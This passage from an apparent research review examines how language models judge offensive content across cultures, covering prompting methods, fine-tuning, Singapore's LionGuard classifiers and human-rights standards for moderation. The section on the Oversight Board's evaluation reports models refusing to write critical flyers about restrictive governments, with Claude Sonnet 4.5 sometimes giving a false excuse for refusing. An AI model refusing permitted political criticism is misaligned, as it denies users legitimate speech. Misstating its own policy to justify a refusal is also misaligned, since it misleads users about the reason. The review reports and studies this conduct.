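Gajewska and colleagues also built more detailed personas. The model picked keywords from the post, looked them up on Wikipedia and invented a person to fit. For a statement that people born abroad shouldn't be allowed to live in the United States, it invented Mrs. Eleanor Ainsworth, a devout Catholic from a small rural town who wants stricter border controls. The model had effectively given her an opinion on immigration before she judged the post, so labels from personas built this way could easily reflect stereotypes.

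Describing the annotator in more detail doesn't reliably help either. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, asked five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters how a person with certain traits would rate a text, and tried every combination of the traits recorded in each dataset. For toxicity, four of the five models did best with one to three traits, and none did best with all eight. Mistral improved the most, with its weighted kappa rising from 0.28 to 0.32 when the prompt gave the annotator's political affiliation and whether they were LGBTQ.

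For offensiveness, three of the five models did best with no persona, and race was the only trait that helped the other two. Even the gains for toxicity may be overstated, because eight traits can form 255 combinations, and the best of so many will often beat the prompt without a persona by chance.

Neither dataset records the annotators' country, but results for other traits are relevant to country prompts. Kamruzzaman and colleagues measured how strongly each trait influenced the human ratings and found no significant link with how much including that trait in the prompt helped the models. The test was weak because each dataset has only five to nine traits. Still, a model won't necessarily do better when told the annotators' country, even though country affects their labels.

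### Supplying cultural background

A name or a persona can only draw on what a model already knows. *LLM-C3MOD* adds information about Korean culture, in three steps:

1. GPT-4o finds phrases in a comment that depend on Korean history, attitudes or internet culture.
2. It searches the web for them and writes a factual note, without judging the comment.
3. Three copies of GPT-4o read the comment and the note and vote on whether it is offensive. If they disagree, three people from outside Korea decide.

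One comment called for Koreans to "root out pro-Japanese collaborators". Two non-Korean participants who read it without a note found it offensive because of the words "root out". Korean annotators did not, because the collaborators had worked with Japan's colonial rulers and are widely condemned in Korea. A note can explain both the historical term and this attitude.

On 12 hand-picked comments, the notes raised GPT-4o's accuracy against Korean labels from 67% to 92%, a gain of about three comments. Non-Korean readers' accuracy rose from 22% to 61% with the notes.

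The effect was much smaller in a larger test on 171 comments. GPT-4o was right on 71% without notes, and the full system on 78%. A single copy of GPT-4o with notes averaged about 74%, so the notes account for only about three points of the gain, or about five comments, which could be chance. The rest of the gain came from voting and from the human reviewers.

The full system improved most on comments about internet culture, from about 66% to 80%, and rose from 69% to 78% on comments that depend on Korean attitudes. It fell from 78% to 75% on comments that require factual knowledge, although web search should be best at supplying facts. That drop is only about two comments.

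A glossary is a simpler way to supply background. In *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2024) used one to help models label Singlish comments. Their prompt defined common insults such as "ceca", a slur for Indian nationals taken from the name of a trade agreement between India and Singapore. It also included labelled examples and instructions to consider each type of harm in turn. They removed the background, the examples and the step-by-step instructions one at a time, and found that the full prompt worked best.

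The test used 200 difficult comments, but the scores cover only those on which all the models agreed. The same team wrote the glossary, chose the comments and labelled them, so the test mainly shows that models can follow this team's definitions.

Platforms could also give a model information about how local users have reacted to a post, but models may rely on it too much. Masud and colleagues gave FlanT5-XXL invented figures for the share of annotators who had found each post in another dataset hateful. The model flagged about 45% of the posts when the share was zero and 81% when it was 100%. An organised campaign of false reports could therefore change a model's labels.

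### Giving examples of local judgments

Labelled examples show a model what annotators consider offensive or harmful. In Muhammad and colleagues' tests on African languages, for example, five such examples greatly improved GPT-4o's score in Twi.

In *Seeing Hate Differently*, Cai and Zafarani (2025) directly compared examples with descriptions of the annotator. They tried to predict each CREHate annotator's vote rather than the country's majority verdict. The descriptions covered eight traits, including nationality, religion and politics.

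| What Llama 2 7B received with the post | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 57.2% |
| The annotator's background | 56.8% |
| Five of the annotator's earlier labels | 61.5% |
| Both | 60.3% |

Giving Llama 2 7B five of an annotator's earlier labels helped more than giving it a full description of the person, and giving it both worked slightly worse than the labels alone. But Llama 2 7B is a weak model from 2023, and without this help it did little better than guessing. GPT-5 reached 71.1% accuracy when given the annotator's background, but Cai and Zafarani don't report its accuracy without the background or with example labels, so we can't tell from this score whether either helps a stronger model.

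Small language models trained on CREHate were about 76% accurate, better than GPT-5. The study's own method, which represents each annotator through combinations of traits, reached 77.4%. Removing the part that represents the annotator lowered accuracy only to 76.2%, so knowing who was judging added only about one point. Nearly all of the method's accuracy came from what it had learned about the posts.

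Cai and Zafarani also checked whether the trained model had learned that people object more to attacks on their own group. They gave it the phrase "These disgusting" followed by either "female" or "male". It predicted higher hate scores for female annotators with both phrases, so it may have learned only that women in the dataset flag more text as hateful.

### Training on a country's labels

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on labelled examples. The meme experiment by Bui and colleagues is the most informative because it included a control, in which the model was trained on American labels instead of Indian ones. Training Qwen2-VL 7B on Indian labels raised its accuracy on Indian labels by 7.1 points, and training it on American labels raised the same measure by 3.6 points. About half of the gain therefore came from training on the task in general, and the other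 3.5 points came from using Indian labels.

Shen and colleagues trained a system that checks its own answers and revises any that don't fit its representation of the culture. Its accuracy on CREHate's Singaporean labels was 6.7 points higher than GPT-4's in 2023, but it was also 4.7 points higher on the American labels. So at most about two points of the improvement were specific to Singapore, and some of that could be chance.

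Saakyan and colleagues tested whether models could predict how raters from four cultural quadrants would judge content. The quadrants were the groups of countries they had used to find culturally sensitive items. They combined 7,119 items from D3CODE, CREHate and DICES-990. They fine-tuned two models, DeBERTa-Large (435 million parameters) and Gemma-3-4B (4 billion), and prompted Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano to answer as raters from each quadrant.

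The models' F1 scores were compared with those of a rule that labels every item unsafe. If 40% of items are unsafe, this rule has a precision of 0.40, because 40% of its flags are correct, and a recall of 1, because it flags every unsafe item. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.40 × 1 / (0.40 + 1), or about 0.57. A model that scores lower on those items does worse by this measure than a rule that ignores their content.

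All four models beat the rule on CREHate and DICES-990. On D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with ratings from all four quadrants, they didn't beat it consistently. They scored about the same as the rule or worse for the quadrant that combines secular and survival values and the one that combines traditional and self-expression values. Saakyan and colleagues conclude that these models can't reliably replace raters from different cultures.

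That conclusion is reasonable, but a model that fails to beat this rule may still have learned something. Suppose a model finds half of the unsafe items, and 60% of the items it flags are unsafe. Its F1 is 0.55, slightly below the rule's 0.57, but it labels 67% of all items correctly, compared with 40% for the rule. Some of the quadrant verdicts are also based on as few as three votes, which makes them hard for any model to predict.

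Saakyan and colleagues didn't test a large frontier model. The closest evidence on whether size would help comes from Ayad and colleagues, whose scenarios about AI conduct were adapted to each of 12 countries. A larger model made little difference there, although each country's majority labels came from only five people. Claude Opus 4.5 had a weighted kappa of 0.633 with those labels, and the much cheaper Gemini 3 Flash had 0.631. Gemini 3 Flash matched the majority on 67.7% of scenarios.

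### Finding the posts that need local reviewers

A model that can't predict each group's judgment may still recognise posts on which the groups are likely to disagree. Saakyan and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa and Gemma to distinguish D3CODE's 485 culturally sensitive comments from 485 that all quadrants considered safe. Gemma's F1 was 0.72 and DeBERTa's was 0.71, both about 15% lower than when the models distinguished safe comments from ones every quadrant considered unsafe.

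The improvement over chance is modest. Half the comments in this test were sensitive, so a rule that flags everything would score 0.67. Gemma's advantage was barely statistically significant, and DeBERTa's was not significant.

Even so, a model like this could save some human effort. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are sensitive, and the model correctly classifies 72% of both the sensitive and the safe comments, which would give an F1 of 0.72 in the balanced test. It would flag 72 sensitive comments and 252 safe ones. A random sample of 324 comments would contain about 32 sensitive ones. But reviewers who read only the flagged comments would miss the other 28 sensitive ones. The model also needs labels from several cultures to train on, so it can reduce the need for local annotators but not eliminate it.

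### Classifiers built for Singapore

LionGuard, a moderation system from the Singaporean government's technology agency, is the best-documented attempt to build a classifier for one country. Foo and Khoo gave GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 their glossary prompt and had them label 138,000 comments from Singaporean forums. They then trained a small classifier on the roughly 100,000 comments where the three models agreed on whether the text was safe.

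LionGuard scored 0.82 on the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure similar to the average precision used in *HateDay*. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.68, Perspective 0.59 and Llama Guard 0.46. However, the test labels came from the same three models as the training labels. The result shows that a small classifier can learn to imitate larger models that have a Singaporean glossary, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the classifier agrees with Singaporeans.

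To check the models' labels, Foo and Khoo had 95 local workers label 11,997 of the comments, three to a comment. All three agreed on whether a comment was safe in only 52.9% of cases. Where the workers and the models were each unanimous, their verdicts matched on 94.1% of comments, but these 3,332 comments are only 28% of the sample and were presumably the easiest to judge. It is unclear how well the models reflect local opinion on the rest.

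In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) improved the method by comparing six language models with six human annotators and using the three models that best matched the annotators to label the data. They trained the new classifier on only 26,207 texts, of which 20,333 were local comments.

The classifier did much better when trained on local text. Its average F1 was 80.3 with only Singaporean comments, 45.3 with only public English datasets, and 81.5 with both. Part of the gap between the first two scores may come from quantity, because the final training set had more than five times as many local comments as public English texts.

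On the Singlish part of RabakBench, LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 88.1, and the best of the six outside systems had 69.6. But a system that flagged everything would score about 87 on that dataset, so LionGuard 2's lead there is not very impressive. A fairer test used 391 cases that Tan and colleagues collected with native speakers. LionGuard 2's F1 was higher than its closest competitor's by 2.4 points in Chinese and 8.3 points in Malay.

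The model remained weak in Tamil, scoring 66.6 on RabakBench, compared with 73.4 for Google's moderation service. Its training data contained almost no Tamil. Adding comments that GPT-4o mini had translated into Malay and Tamil made results worse, apparently because the translations lost some of the toxicity or context.

### The cost of local labels

Foo and Khoo paid 0.20 Singapore dollars per label, or about 32 dollars an hour. Their three votes on each of 11,997 comments therefore cost about 7,200 Singapore dollars. At the same rate, five votes on each of CREHate's 1,580 posts would cost 1,580 Singapore dollars. Rates vary widely between countries. Ayad and colleagues paid annotators 13 US dollars an hour in the United States, 7 in Nigeria and 5 in India. These figures exclude recruitment, which can be harder than paying annotators. For example, Bui and colleagues couldn't find enough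 annotators living in India and China.

Training a model to judge as people in a given country would can take very little computing power. LionGuard 2 retrains in less than two minutes on an ordinary processor. Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned a much larger model, Llama Guard 3, for 16 hours on a high-end graphics processor. It did slightly worse than LionGuard 2 on their own test but four points better on RabakBench's Singlish texts.

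### Comparing the methods

The table gives one result for each method, comparing a model's accuracy with and without it. The tests differ too much to rank the methods strictly.

| Method | Model and labels | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the country | GPT-4, Singaporean majority labels | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| Describing the annotator | Llama 2 7B, individual votes in five countries | 57.2% | 56.8% |
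| Notes on cultural references | GPT-4o, Korean labels | 71% | 74% |
| Five earlier labels | Llama 2 7B, individual votes in five countries | 57.2% | 61.5% |
| Training on local labels | Qwen2-VL 7B, Indian majority labels | 62.3% | 69.4% |

The methods that gave the model new information did better than those that only asked it to take a different point of view. The most useful information depends on why the model is wrong. If it fails to recognize "ceca" as a slur, a glossary entry can fix the problem on the day the word appears. If it interprets a joke correctly but rates it as less offensive than local readers do, it needs examples of their judgments.

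Whichever method platforms choose, they need some local labels to tell whether it worked. At Foo and Khoo's rate, five votes on each of 500 posts would cost 500 Singapore dollars. Those votes would be enough to detect a large improvement, but not one of two or three points.

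## Should a model follow local norms of offence?

A model needs local knowledge to understand a post, but it shouldn't always judge the post as most local people would. Local majorities are an especially poor guide when a post attacks a minority or criticises a government. Disagreement between a model and local annotators is therefore only sometimes a fault in the model.

Accuracy scores can't show when a model should follow local norms. The CREHate and Multi3Hate papers don't treat any country's labels as more correct than another's. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that accuracy is a misleading goal for moderation because it ignores the difference between easy and hard cases. Huang proposes legitimacy as the goal instead, which roughly means that users have good reason to accept the decisions.

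### One standard based on human rights law

The Oversight Board judges Meta's decisions in every country by international human rights law, mainly the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 19 of the covenant protects freedom of expression, and Article 20 requires states to ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The covenant binds only states, but under UN principles, companies should respect human rights too. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) extends this argument to companies that build language models.

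The Rabat Plan of Action gives guidance on where incitement begins. About 45 experts contributed to it at meetings in Vienna, Nairobi, Bangkok, Santiago and Rabat, so it isn't a purely Western document. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) published it in its *Informe anual de la Alta Comisionada de las Naciones Unidas* (2013). The introduction separates speech that should be a crime, speech that may justify a civil suit, and speech that deserves no penalty but still raises concerns about tolerance.

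UN guidance quoted by the Carter Center lists six criteria for deciding whether speech is a crime: context, speaker, intent, content and form, reach, and likelihood of actual harm. A statement must meet all six, according to a summary from ICLRS (2022), a centre for the study of law and religion. Many posts that annotators label "hate" would probably not meet them all.

This standard works well for the D3CODE comment that told the Roman Catholic Church to "wise up", on which raters from different groups of countries disagreed sharply. OHCHR's introduction says that restrictions should protect people, not religions or institutions, from attack. The comment criticises an institution, so a model that allows it is right by this standard, even in a country where most people object.

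The CREHate post that praises Uganda for fighting "violent homosexuality" is a harder case. Article 20 doesn't mention sexual orientation, so its wording doesn't clearly require states to ban such a post. States may still restrict some hateful speech under article 19, but the restriction must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim such as equality, and be necessary and proportionate, according to further UN guidance quoted by the Carter Center. The law therefore allows states to differ on speech about sexual minorities, the topic on which countries agreed least in Multi3Hate.

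A model given only the text also can't apply most of the six criteria, because it lacks information about who wrote the post, how many people will read it and whether violence is likely. A single legal standard still depends on local knowledge. OHCHR's introduction says that decisions about incitement must consider local conditions, history and tensions, and that they need an independent judiciary.

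A model may also apply the same written rule differently in different places. In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) distinguish precise rules, such as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, from open standards, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. They argue that Facebook made its written hate speech policy more rule-like over the years, while its AI enforces the policy more like an open standard, through vast numbers of tiny, unwritten rules. This is a legal argument rather than a measurement, but it explains how a company could enforce the same policy differently in Singapore and the United States.

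### Local standards

The best argument for local standards is that a post's meaning and effect depend on who reads it. A model that ignored this would misjudge posts under any standard, for example by treating "aboki" as an insult in northern Nigeria.

Uniform judgments also concentrate power. Wisniak (2025) warns of an "algorithmic monoculture" in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a study for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). Most platforms adapt models from a few developers, so one developer's choices can affect what people may say on many platforms. Free-expression experts from the UN and three regional organisations similarly warned that AI moderation could erase linguistic and cultural diversity, in a 2025 declaration quoted by the EFF, a digital rights group.

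These critics want moderation to reflect local languages and contexts, but they don't argue that local majorities should decide what people may say. Governments that demand compliance with national speech laws come closer to that position. The Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* warns that building such demands into moderation systems could turn AI into "a conduit for indirect state control".

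In Thailand, criticising the royal family can be a crime, so a model that followed local norms might label such criticism harmful. But the Oversight Board, citing the UN Human Rights Committee, considers laws that punish criticism of the authorities incompatible with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Annotators there may also be afraid to give their real opinion, so their labels could reflect the law more than local views.

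Local annotators can say both what a post means and whether people there accept it. Most datasets combine the two in a single label. If researchers asked about them separately, a platform could learn from Ugandans what a phrase implies about gay people without letting a majority decide whether gay people deserve protection.

People in the same country don't always understand a post the same way. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, describes users who post a juice box emoji as a code for Jews. Annotators who live in the same country as those users may not know the code.

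### How majority votes treat minorities

A country label gives every annotator equal weight, whether or not the post is about them. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a country and all its members consider a post about them hateful. If 30% of everyone else agrees, then 37% of the country considers the post hateful (0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 30%).

- A random panel of five would include nobody from the minority 59% of the time.
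- The panel's majority would call the post hateful about 27% of the time.
- With a panel of 101 people, that chance would fall below 1%.

Larger panels make a country label more reliable, but here they also make the minority more certain to be outvoted, so a model that matched the label perfectly would leave the post up.

The comment about Malays in CREHate may be a real example. Its Australian and British labels were "hate", but its Singaporean label was not. The dataset doesn't identify which Singaporean annotators were Malay, so nobody can check how they voted.

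Researchers could instead recruit members of the targeted group and report their votes separately, to show when a majority overrules them. Recruiting sexual minorities may be impossible in countries that punish homosexuality, because openly gay annotators could put themselves at risk by taking part.

Giving each group the final say would cause other problems. Members of a group disagree, and some may object to legitimate criticism. If only devout Catholics judged the comment about their church, they might well remove it. The targeted group's votes are important evidence of harm, but a platform still needs a rule that protects criticism of institutions.

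Strict rules don't necessarily help minorities. The Rabat Plan describes a common pattern in which states fail to prosecute real incitement while using vague incitement laws against minorities. A model trained on those decisions could learn to miss real incitement and wrongly flag what minorities say.

### Refusals to criticise repressive governments

The Oversight Board's evaluation suggests what can happen when models absorb restrictive local rules. In March 2026, the Board tested ten models from six companies, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two DeepSeek models. It asked them about leaders and institutions in five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

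There were seven requests, each repeated five times for every target. All were in English and came from an internet address in Australia. The Board received 13,524 usable replies.

| What the Board asked for | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| A critical protest flyer or satirical poem | 14% | 34% |
| A yes-or-no political opinion | 41% | 41% |
| A justification of violence, or a poem depicting or endorsing it | 94% | 92% |

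The models were more than twice as likely to refuse to write critical material about restrictive governments as about other governments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III in all five attempts. It refused all five times when the flyer was against Xi Jinping, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or the king of Thailand, sometimes claiming that it didn't write such material about any political leader.

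Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of requests for critical material about permissive places and 59% of those about restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%, respectively. Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, so the gap between permissive and restrictive places is avoidable.

The Board says it can't determine the cause. Taiwan protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, so models may avoid politically sensitive topics in general. They may also have learned from news reports that protesting is dangerous in some countries. The size of the effect is uncertain too, because there were only ten places. In the Board's statistical model, the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.1.

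The evaluation doesn't show how models label content. A model that refuses to write a flyer against the Thai king might still label such a flyer harmless. Researchers could find out by asking the same models to judge flyers written by other models.

The Board also did not ask the models to follow local rules. The user appeared to be in Australia, where such criticism is legal, yet several models treated governments with restrictive laws differently. If developers trained a model to match the labels of people living under those laws, they could similarly spread the restrictions to users in other countries.

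### A common minimum with local adjustment

One compromise is for platforms to apply some rules everywhere and adapt the rest to local readers. In every country, they would ban incitement to violence and allow criticism of governments and religions.

Platforms already use one form of local adjustment, geo-blocking, which hides a post in countries where the law forbids it but leaves it visible elsewhere. The Oversight Board describes this as a less restrictive way to deal with national laws that conflict with human rights. Wisniak mentions milder adjustments, including warning labels, lower placement in feeds, and tools that let users choose what they see. With such tools, a Catholic user could filter out insults to the church without removing them for others.

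Geo-blocking works best if the country's rule stays outside the model. The model can identify criticism of the Thai king, and a separate, published rule can determine whether Thai users see it. Outsiders can then examine and challenge the rule. If developers instead train the model on Thai labels, the restriction becomes hard to find and may affect users elsewhere.

Even so, people in Thailand lose access to the criticism, and someone still has to decide what the common minimum covers. The Uganda post shows why that decision matters. If the minimum covers attacks on gay people, majorities in some countries may see it as a foreign rule, but if it doesn't, gay users will have the least protection where hostility towards them is greatest. The case for covering these attacks is stronger, because a minimum is meant to protect people whom a local majority won't.

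### Scrutiny of Meta's new systems

The Oversight Board's leaders welcomed some of Meta's plans to moderate with more advanced AI. In their reply, Aswad and colleagues said the change could reduce wrongful removals and improve moderation in languages with little online text. But they worried about models deciding what stays online "without human rights considerations necessarily at their core". They asked companies to explain how they align models with human rights standards, and to audit the models regularly so that people can correct and retrain them.

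On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board announced that it was preparing guidance for the whole industry. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) says the work will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's system, and asks the public when models should pass cases to people, how they perform in poorly served languages, and how to audit them.

The Board doesn't appear to have published this guidance by early December, but in October it found repeated failures around elections in the United States and Brazil, including wrongful removals and harmful posts left up, according to The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026). One case was the temporary loss of the "No Kings" protest account, which Meta blamed on automated systems that reacted to very frequent activity. The case is therefore weak evidence of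 how language models judge text.

Local knowledge is useful for judging offensive content. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) concerns a case, announced on 2 December, about an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and a profile picture of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders. Many reviewers outside Romania might not recognise the leaders.

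ECNL is more sceptical than the Board about letting models make final decisions. It reviewed over 200 academic papers and analysed the human rights at stake. Its *Algorithmic gatekeepers* concludes that models are most promising for helping to sort cases, explain decisions and speed up appeals. Wisniak argues that people should make the final decisions, and that platforms want to replace moderators mainly to save money.

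Some of Wisniak's technical criticism is too broad for newer models. In the April 2025 study, Wisniak says that language models lack true contextual understanding. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, has since recognised most of the harmful Chinese slang in one test. But the argument about accountability doesn't depend on accuracy, because a model can be right more often than a moderator and still leave a user with no useful explanation or way to appeal.

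Recent accounts from inside Meta support the case for human review. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian the AI struggles with nuance, especially outside English, and that some moderation teams have only half to two thirds of their former staff. Meta rejects this account, citing its own tests in which the AI made fewer mistakes than people. Both could be true, because an average across all content can hide poor results in smaller languages.

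An Arabic report on the same investigation, Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), adds that accounts posting about LGBT topics and reproductive health disappeared in Europe. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored counted 657 account removals in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. These cases may not be typical, and the count doesn't show how many removals were mistaken or involved language models.

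### Practical options

Even without agreeing on one standard, platforms and researchers can start by reporting labels by country instead of combining them into a single "correct" answer. If they also published the individual votes, with information about the annotators where this is safe, readers could see when a majority outvoted the group under attack.

Platforms could send posts that people in different countries judge differently to local reviewers. Only a small share of posts seems to be culturally sensitive, so reviewers wouldn't need to see everything. But the models that Saakyan and colleagues trained to find such posts miss many of them, so a platform would also need to check a random sample of the rest. It would also have to keep enough local reviewers, which is difficult if it makes large staff cuts.

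The reviewers should have a clear task, such as explaining what a post means, whom it targets and how dangerous it is in the local situation. The platform could then apply its published rules to that explanation. This would use the reviewers' knowledge without asking them to vote on a minority's rights.

Publishing error rates by language would show where performance is weak. Wisniak wants laws that require platforms to disclose accuracy rates, and Aswad and colleagues asked Meta to share test results across cultures. Global averages aren't enough because they can hide poor performance in some languages. For example, Facebook's enforcement precision would still be about 91% if 5% of removals were in poorly served languages and only 60% of those were correct, as long as 93% of the other removals were correct.

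Platforms should also estimate how much hate they miss, which requires people to label random posts that stayed up. Three votes on each of 20,000 posts would cost about 12,000 Singapore dollars at the rate LionGuard's developers paid, which a large company can afford. If 0.7% of the posts were hateful, as in *HateDay*, the sample would contain about 140 hateful posts. For languages spoken in many countries, such as English and Spanish, separate figures for each country would be more useful.

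Anyone who reports an error rate should say what counts as an error. A company could report separately how often its models depart from its rules and how often they disagree with local annotators. If the models follow the rules well but often disagree with the annotators, the dispute is about the rules, and a model that applies them more accurately won't resolve it.
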